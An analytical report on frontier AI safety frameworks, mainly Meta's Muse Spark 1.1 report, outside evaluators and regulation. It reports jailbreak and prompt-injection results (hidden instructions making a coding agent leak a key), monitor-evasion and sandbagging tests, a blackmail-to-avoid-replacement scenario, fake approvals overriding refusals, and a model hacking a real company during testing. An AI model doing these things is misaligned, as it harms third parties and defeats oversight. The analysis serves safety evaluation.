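Meta then repeated the requests using a fixed set of common tricks, such as asking the model to play a character. Muse Spark's refusal rate on BioTIER fell only slightly, to 96.8%. But the same tricks made all three rivals refuse more often than they did when asked directly, with GPT-5.5, for example, rising from 69.2% to 73.8%. Tricks that work worse than asking directly aren't a demanding test, so this result is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a skilled attacker. The chapter includes no attacks that adapt to the model's answers, although Meta used such attacks for cyber.

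### Cyber capability

Muse Spark 1.1 is much better at hacking than its predecessor but worse than its main rivals. It reproduced 59.0% of the flaws in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real open-source software. It did much worse on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, solving 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, while GPT-5.5 solved 129. The developers and benchmark teams used different set-ups, so these comparisons are approximate, but a gap that large is probably real.

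The CyberGym score may understate what the model can do. Meta found that the model succeeded in 73% of runs in which it used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs, and in 57% of other runs. It used such tools in well under 10% of runs. Meta attributes this to inconsistent tool use rather than a limit on the model's ability. The model may have used the debugger mostly on easier tasks, but a customer could tell it to use one every time. Meta's framework commits it to looking for easily fixed failures like this.

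The 0.5% on CyScenarioBench is one success in 200 attempts, 20 at each of ten multi-stage attacks. Under Meta's framework, one undetected success in ten tries at a realistic corporate-scale attack is enough for a "high" rating. If the model's true success rate on the attack it completed is 1 in 20, it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The model may therefore be close to the limit, though the average makes it look far away. Meta doesn't say whether the attack set off any alarms or whether these networks count as corporate-scale, so "cannot rule out" is a fair conclusion.

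Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is an outside assessment of the first Muse Spark, not Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular, which also created CyScenarioBench, concluded that the model knew many attack techniques but couldn't combine them into effective multi-step operations, and that it didn't materially change the cyber threat landscape. It also noted that the model's performance fell when it had to move from one machine to another.

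Muse Spark 1.1 has improved at this. It got a first foothold in six of the ten scenarios, up from three, and then moved through the network in four, up from none. Irregular's reassuring verdict on the earlier model therefore can't be applied to the newer one.

### What the 3.9% attack success rate means

For what it calls catastrophic cyber misuse, Meta reports an attack success rate of 3.9%. Suppose this were the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and that attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

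1 − (1 − 0.039)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86

An attacker would then get through in 86% of cases, which would be hard to call a safe margin.

The 3.9% is the share of requests on which an automated attacker eventually succeeded, not a rate per attempt. For each of the 254 requests in the test, the attacker rewrites both the request and the developer's instructions to the model until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Meta counts a success if any of three answers breaks its policy. It ran this test on the System version, with all the filters on. The attacker got a harmful answer to about 10 requests, and Meta doesn't state how many rounds that took.

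The chance of success per answer must therefore be lower. If the attacker had only one round and the three answers were independent, it would be about 1.3%, and 50 answers would produce at least one success 48% of the time. With more rounds, the chance per answer would be even lower.

The original 86% is roughly the chance of success for an attacker who tries 50 different harmful requests and needs an answer to any one of them. Someone who needs help with one particular attack has about a 3.9% chance, even after all the rewriting. That's a considerable obstacle, unless they have a better method than Meta's automated attacker. Meta acknowledges limitations in its attacks and calls universal and adaptive jailbreaks an open problem.

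The independence assumption nearly held in another test in the report, so it may not be too pessimistic. The security company GraySwan tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A single attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, and at least one of 100 different attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 26%. This was a different kind of attack, but it shows that an attacker who keeps changing approach can raise a tiny success rate about as fast as the simple formula predicts.

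In the simple calculation, closing an account after five attempts would cut the chance of success from 86% to 18%. Meta would have to close it after two to get below 10%. An attacker with ten accounts and five attempts on each would again have an 86% chance of success, unless Meta noticed that the accounts were connected. Meta doesn't report how quickly its monitoring catches misuse, so nobody outside the company can turn the 3.9% into a level of risk.

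Meta's safeguards do compare well with its rivals'. In the same test, two of the three rivals complied with 18.1% and 20.1% of requests, while the third did slightly better than Meta, at 3.1%. Meta's table lists the third as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its text implies that it was GPT-5.5. Meta's result is partly due to refusing more in general. The System version refused 11.7% of legitimate security questions in chat, while no rival refused more than 2.2%.

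Meta's launch post claimed "strong resistance" to prompt injection, which goes further than the report does. In one of the report's tests, attackers hid instructions in a software project's documentation to make a coding agent leak a secret key. They succeeded 24.2% of the time on the first try and 68.2% within five tries, compared with 1.5% and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta deliberately ran this test without system-level defences, and it advises developers to add their own. That's good advice, but it makes the safety of products built on the model depend partly on customers Meta doesn't control.

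### Loss of control

For loss of control, Meta looked at whether the model could speed up AI research so much that testers couldn't keep up, deliberately underperform in tests, or get around the systems that monitor it. Meta calls its numerical thresholds here "reference points", which inform the rating but don't decide it.

The model exceeded the first of these reference points, solving 24 of 42 hard software tasks at least once when Meta had set the limit at half. Meta responded with further tests, including 20 AI research tasks on which a score of 1.0 matches the best published human result. The model averaged 0.77 and beat the human result on seven tasks. Meta concluded that the model couldn't reliably carry out AI research over a sustained period. That seems right for now, although Meta says in the launch post that its researchers already use the model to automate some model development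 and evaluation.

The evidence on monitoring is mixed. The model exceeded the human reference level on two of four stealth tasks, up from one for its predecessor. On one of them it scored 65.5% against a reference level of 25%. In a separate test, it completed a hidden side task along with its main one only 6.8% of the time while a monitor read its reasoning. That result is reassuring as long as companies keep monitoring the reasoning and models keep writing down what they plan to do.

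Meta also tested situational awareness, meaning how well the model understands its own circumstances. The model solved 7 of 11 tasks, which Meta says is below the level that would prompt further investigation. The Helpful version, which Meta uses elsewhere as an upper bound, solved only 5. A small margin on this test is hard to trust when two versions of the same model differ by two tasks.

There's better evidence that the model wasn't hiding its abilities. When Meta told the model that its performance would decide whether it continued to exist, its reasoning became more strategic, and it sometimes reasoned that exceeding a safe level of capability would lead to a shutdown. But its scores on chemical and biological tests changed by less than three percentage points on average. In the ordinary tests of dangerous capabilities, it rarely showed awareness of being tested (2.2% of the time).

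The behavioural tests are less convincing. One puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email and gives it no way to protect its goals or avoid replacement except by doing harm, such as blackmail. Muse Spark 1.1 took the harmful action in 1.1% of cases, compared with 47.7% for its predecessor. But it suspected a test in 75% of cases, and it caused harm in 0.3% of those, compared with 4.1% of the rest. Meta's text wrongly attributes the 4% rate to the cases where the model suspected a test.

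The rate that matters for real use is closer to 4.1% than to 1.1%, if either applies outside such an artificial scenario. Meta warns that its comparison is preliminary, since the cases where the model showed suspicion may have differed in other ways. Even so, 4.1% is a big improvement on 47.7%, though not as big as the headline figure suggests. The first Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo Research had seen, so Meta had reason to put this correction next to the main result.

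In a broader set of 437 scenarios, automated testers pressed the model to break Meta's rules for its behaviour. They ran each scenario six times, and Meta judged the model by its worst run. The model broke the rules in 19.5% of scenarios. In many of the worst cases, it refused repeatedly, then gave in when shown a fake approval. These scenarios were designed to cause failures, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But a model that accepts fake approvals is harder to control with instructions.

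### The August break-in

On 5 August, less than a month after the launch, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cyber test. Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's systems. Irregular notified Meta, which said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective.

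Meta's statement referred only to "one of our models". According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, sources told The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the company's internal environment. Irregular said the incident involved the same set-up error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and no sandbox escape or sophisticated cyber action.

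In a letter to Meta that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The office questioned Meta's containment, its ability to notice unusual behaviour as it happens, and how the company decides to reduce a model's guardrails for a test.

Irregular has explained how the model reached the internet, but customers can deliberately give the model internet access through Meta's developer service. The more important difference from the test is that customers get a model with safeguards, and most don't ask it to hack anything. It also matters whether the model recognised that its target was real. In Anthropic's incidents, one model stopped when it recognised this and another carried on. Neither Meta nor Irregular addressed this point in the statements the press quoted on 5 August.

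Meta's cyber claim is about the risk from the released model with its safeguards on, so the break-in doesn't directly contradict it. The break-in does support Meta's decision to treat the model as potentially "high", because a model that almost never completes a simulated network attack still broke into a real company. Real targets can be easier than simulated ones, and unsophisticated attacks can work.

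It is harder to reconcile with the loss-of-control claim. Nothing suggests that people were unable to regain control of the model, but Meta's tests concentrated on research ability, deliberate underperformance and evading monitors. They wouldn't have detected a model that attacks the wrong target by mistake while carrying out its task. A "moderate or lower" rating from those tests is therefore no evidence that a model will stay within its authorised targets.

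### How the first five premises hold up

The evidence for the first five premises behind Meta's claim varies a lot.

1. The threshold lies below serious harm. This is plausible but unproven. "Substantially contribute" is a fairly cautious standard, and Meta applied it cautiously to cyber. But Meta doesn't say how much harm a model rated "moderate or lower" could still do.

2. The distance to the threshold covers error and growth. Meta hasn't shown this for any of the three risks. It claims no distance below "high" for two of them, and for loss of control the model has already passed some of the reference points. Between one version and the next, the score on simple hacking puzzles rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta wrote at launch that it had "even more capable models in training", so a distance measured in July would need frequent checking.

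3. The tests find what the model can do. This mostly holds for knowledge and short tasks, where Meta removed the model's refusal training and found little sign of deliberate underperformance. It's doubtful for longer cyber tasks, given the neglected debugger, and Meta has too little evidence about how much the model helps people in a laboratory.

4. The safeguards hold. They hold well against ordinary requests and better than most rivals' against Meta's automated cyber attacks. Whether they hold against a skilled person with time and several accounts is unknown, because Meta discloses too little about its monitoring and didn't report adaptive attacks on its biological safeguards.

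5. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. This is the weakest of the five. The model behaved measurably worse when it didn't suspect a test, and if the reports naming Muse Spark 1.1 are right, it broke into a real company within weeks of a report that rated its loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower".

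## Self-certification and outside review

The sixth premise behind Meta's claim is that outsiders can rely on the people who judged the model. These are mainly Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

Meta's framework is inconsistent about who can approve a release. One passage lets either the Director or the Chief AI Officer approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. On both readings, the Director can't block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and oversees all the testing and safeguards, so the person responsible for the tests also decides whether the model passed.

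Meta's board oversees compliance in general, and employees can report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they prefer. But under the planned procedure, every report eventually goes to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and an internal governance team, even a report alleging that the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous model.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides and can reject the recommendation. A safety committee of the board can reverse that decision.

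Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its framework named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve its response when a model triggered an alert. Committees are probably harder to pressure than one executive, but they also make it less clear who is to blame for a bad decision.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, also have a say in major decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds that ordinary staff can read the company's unredacted Risk Reports. This is a useful check because the people who work on the models are the most likely to spot a bad argument.

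Few companies have an executive whose main job is to manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored companies on whether they described such a role, giving Anthropic 75% and three others 25%. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, didn't describe one. Meta has since added a Director of Alignment and Risk, but that person answers to the executive who approves releases.

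### The case for letting companies judge themselves

The best argument for self-certification is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. They have the training records, the unreleased versions and the staff who saw what went wrong. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, its view of the likely bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outsider with only the public model might never have corrected its first mistake. But METR could correct itself because Anthropic let it see the data, so the example supports giving outsiders more access rather than relying on self-certification.

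Expertise is also scarce. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review isn't feasible yet because there are no well-established organisations to do it. The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face supports this. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had a total of six days on site. If they had split the agents' 70,000 messages and files between them and worked eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people.

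Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create the organisations it says are missing, for instance by committing to work with them. Outsiders also find things that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but it then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

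Another argument against outside review is that it takes too long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, while Apollo Research's current assessment at OpenAI will take four months. A company that waited for a full outside review before every release would fall behind or publish reviews of models it had already replaced. This is a good reason not to repeat every test from scratch, but a weaker reason to avoid outside review of monitoring, security and decision-making, which change less between models.

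Finally, a company that makes false claims risks its reputation and a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but defending against them will be expensive, and other companies will have noticed the lawsuit.

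The threat of punishment only works if somebody finds out what happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but a company that didn't look would have avoided the damage to its reputation.

### Money and missing evidence

The obvious objection to self-certification is that the developer judging a model makes money when the model passes. In November, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The planned listing gave the company a financial reason not to announce that a model was too dangerous to sell.

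Anthropic says its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. This doesn't show that anyone acted on the incentive, but it is an unusually direct admission that self-certification can distort the result.

Companies reply that they often accept large costs for safety. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated values, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with his own list, which included delaying the release of Mythos and aggressively filtering biology questions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices cost the company a lot. They suggest that Anthropic cares about more than revenue, but they can't show how it decides when the evidence is ambiguous and the cost is much higher.

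Outsiders also can't check evidence they haven't seen. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the speed of the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said removing the evidence was justified because it was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

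McCandlish has a point, since a public guide to speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was worried about. But this doesn't explain why the company alone should choose what to remove. A regulator or a second group of reviewers could read the full version in confidence.

The redactions matter because METR's findings bear on one of Anthropic's thresholds. On 22 September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research. METR was already studying the company's data, and on 5 November it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice the earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, though this wasn't an official METR finding.

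Her reading is reasonable, because the threshold covers an AI-driven doubling of progress that seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and it saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But the estimate is just under 2, METR was uncertain about the causes, and it had data from several weeks after Anthropic's decision. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy "in the coming weeks". Until someone publishes more of the evidence, outsiders have to rely on either the company's judgement or METR's.

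### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's original pledge to pause if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities.

Anthropic divided its old commitments in two, mainly because of competition. It reasoned that the total risk depends on every leading developer, so if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, it would lose influence and the ability to do safety research, and the world might be no safer. Under the new division, Anthropic would keep its existing protections for chemical and biological risks whatever its rivals did. Stronger measures, such as security able to keep out government hackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

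The old pledge had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many readers understandably thought the pledge was firm.

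Williams and Freund give the new version a qualified defence. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its reasoning. They prefer the last option, and they value the new Risk Reports because these also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

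They still have serious objections to dropping the pledge. It makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more in return. They also suggest commitments Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval above a certain level of capability.

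thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. In a follow-up post with the same title, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

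The two sides mostly agree about what happened, so asking whether Anthropic acted in good faith would not settle the dispute. Anthropic gave up a rule when it concluded that following the rule alone would be too great a burden. Its reasons may be sound, and Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest weak policy is better than a strong one that nobody will follow. But the objection that a self-certifying company can change a rule once it becomes burdensome holds in this case.

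One advantage of the new version, 3.0, may be that Anthropic has less reason to deny crossing the AI research threshold, because crossing it mainly obliges the company to pursue safety goals it has already set for itself. METR's November findings give Anthropic a chance to show that this works.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception into its framework in advance. It allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, provided they remain more protective than the rival's.

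Publishing the conditions in advance is better than rewriting a rule under pressure, because everyone can read them beforehand. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's model is comparable and whether the extra risk is meaningful, and both questions are hard enough that a company could honestly reach the answer that suits it.

The clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards toward those of a less careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with a similar exception could do the same. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way because several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

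### Late and missing system cards

A company can also avoid scrutiny by publishing its evidence late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

A model labeled experimental can still harm the people who already have access to it. OpenAI's explanation is more reasonable, since a full report on a model weaker than existing ones would add little. But the company decides what counts as a frontier model, so it also decides when it has to publish a report.

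Meta published its report on Muse Spark 1.1 on time, but in its framework the company promises only to publish such reports "in a timely manner", without a deadline. Meta also promises to update a report promptly if an event, such as a model's involvement in a major incident, materially changes its risk assessment. The August break-in appears to be the kind of event this rule covers.

### What the outside gradings measure

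In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on and a suggestion for improvement, 780 entries in all.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. This may partly be because a young industry is being judged against standards that other industries developed over decades. But the companies could do much better with existing practices, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would score 54%.

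The gap was widest for governance, which covers decision-making and oversight. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These shortcomings are hard to excuse because companies can appoint auditors without any scientific breakthrough.

These scores measure what companies have put in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that documents may not reflect practice, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic ranked first, but its models broke into three organisations the following year. A score can also fall without any change in practice. Anthropic would presumably lose marks for dropping its pledge to pause, although it kept its existing protections in place.

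The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts assigns the grades using more than 30 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D.

The index covers what companies have done as well as their frameworks, but it depends partly on what they report about themselves. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the outside testers of its o3 model as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It said the testers received early versions as well as the final release candidates, but this doesn't show what they asked for and didn't get.

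### Different kinds of outside check

Companies often describe any outside involvement as independent testing, although the checks answer quite different questions.

| Kind of check | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | Irregular's hacking tests | What the model did when specialists tested it | Whether the company drew the right conclusion |
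| Government test | CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | The same, from a tester that doesn't depend on the company's money | Anything outside the voluntary agreement |
| Review of the company's argument | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence the company left out or never collected |
| Audit of compliance | Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Whether the company followed its rules | Whether the rules are good enough |

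The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Both are needed because a company could pass a confirmatory assessment by carefully running the wrong tests.

A firm that depends on a few developers for testing contracts has a reason not to upset them. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, companies give it access and free use of their models, and it depends on them to grant access again.

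Reviewers can find weaknesses in an argument without running new experiments. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A compliance audit wouldn't have caught this, because Anthropic had published the report as its policy required.

Outside tests can also cause accidents. In August, OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had seen its models act beyond the intended boundaries. So companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about who tests their models and how, along with a less legitimate wish to avoid bad news.

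METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further than a review of one company's case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions. This is stronger evidence of Meta's openness than a test Meta commissioned. But the exercise ended almost four months before the launch of Muse Spark 1.1, and it didn't cover the chemical and biological risks in Meta's claim.

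### When Anthropic has to ask an outsider

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The reviewer assesses, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

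Both conditions are narrow, and Anthropic judges the second one itself. Outside review isn't required for a heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability bar, or for a lightly redacted report on a more dangerous model. A third party also reviews once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, such as publishing reports on time. This review is useful, but it can't show that the reports are correct.

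Anthropic does more than these rules require, but it does so voluntarily and can stop. SecureBio published a trial review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The idea resembles bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't see the risks in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

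Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. This was an odd choice, since a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

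Accenture also seems to fall short of a standard that Anthropic has since set. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it isn't independent in any ordinary sense, because it is a partner that helps sell Claude.

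The arrangement with METR is much better. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally protected material or, in general, model designs. METR doesn't need approval to publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far.

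These terms improve on those for METR's November report, which the two organisations had arranged separately and from which Anthropic could redact whatever it liked. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other partners have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

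OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Some material off limits, redactions in fixed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, with a broader second assessment still under discussion |
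| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring training and fixing unwanted behaviour | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

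Apollo has negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where information is missing.

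thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose capable partners, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes similar objections. OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

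Altman promised employee-level access, and Anthropic had given METR roughly that a month earlier, so OpenAI limited the scope more by choice than because of any practical obstacle. OpenAI does describe this as a first phase, and it would be unfair to expect every evaluator to have full access on the first day.

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who saw the firings may be careful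 about what they tell Apollo, particularly since OpenAI chooses who gets interviewed.

OpenAI and Transluce hope to do a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would give Transluce information about how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model, which none of the first four projects is set up to examine.

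## What laws and regulators require

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws that make some of the promises in these frameworks binding. The laws differ in whether a developer must follow a framework, who checks compliance, and how large the penalties can be.

| Law | Must the developer have a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Who checks? | Maximum fine |
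|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if it signed the Code's safety chapter | Yes, if it signed | The European Commission, and usually independent evaluators for companies that signed | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | The Attorney General, after the fact | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | A new state office, without required audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
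| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Europe

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice.

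A developer that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must write a framework, implement it, and send the Commission a report on each model, normally before release. In the report, the developer must justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin.

The developer must bring in independent evaluators in addition to running its own tests. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Both exceptions are sensible, but they could cover many releases, because companies now update their models every few months and qualified evaluators are scarce.

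The public sees less than the Commission does. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. But it never promised to apply the Code's safety margin, so the Commission can't simply hold Muse Spark 1.1 to it.

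The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could face a fine of up to €6 billion.

The Commission sent requests for information that same month. It can send these without alleging a violation, but under Article 101 it can fine a company for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

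### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A large developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

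The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company could write that it hires outside testers when it thinks they would be useful, and then comply without ever hiring any.

California's law sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model assists with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or similar crime unsupervised, or escapes control. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law while staying below the level of harm that OpenAI's thresholds address.

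SB 53 also requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release. Google and xAI both missed that standard in 2025, before the law applied. Because the law defines a frontier model by computing power, a company can't avoid the duty just by saying that a model isn't at the frontier.

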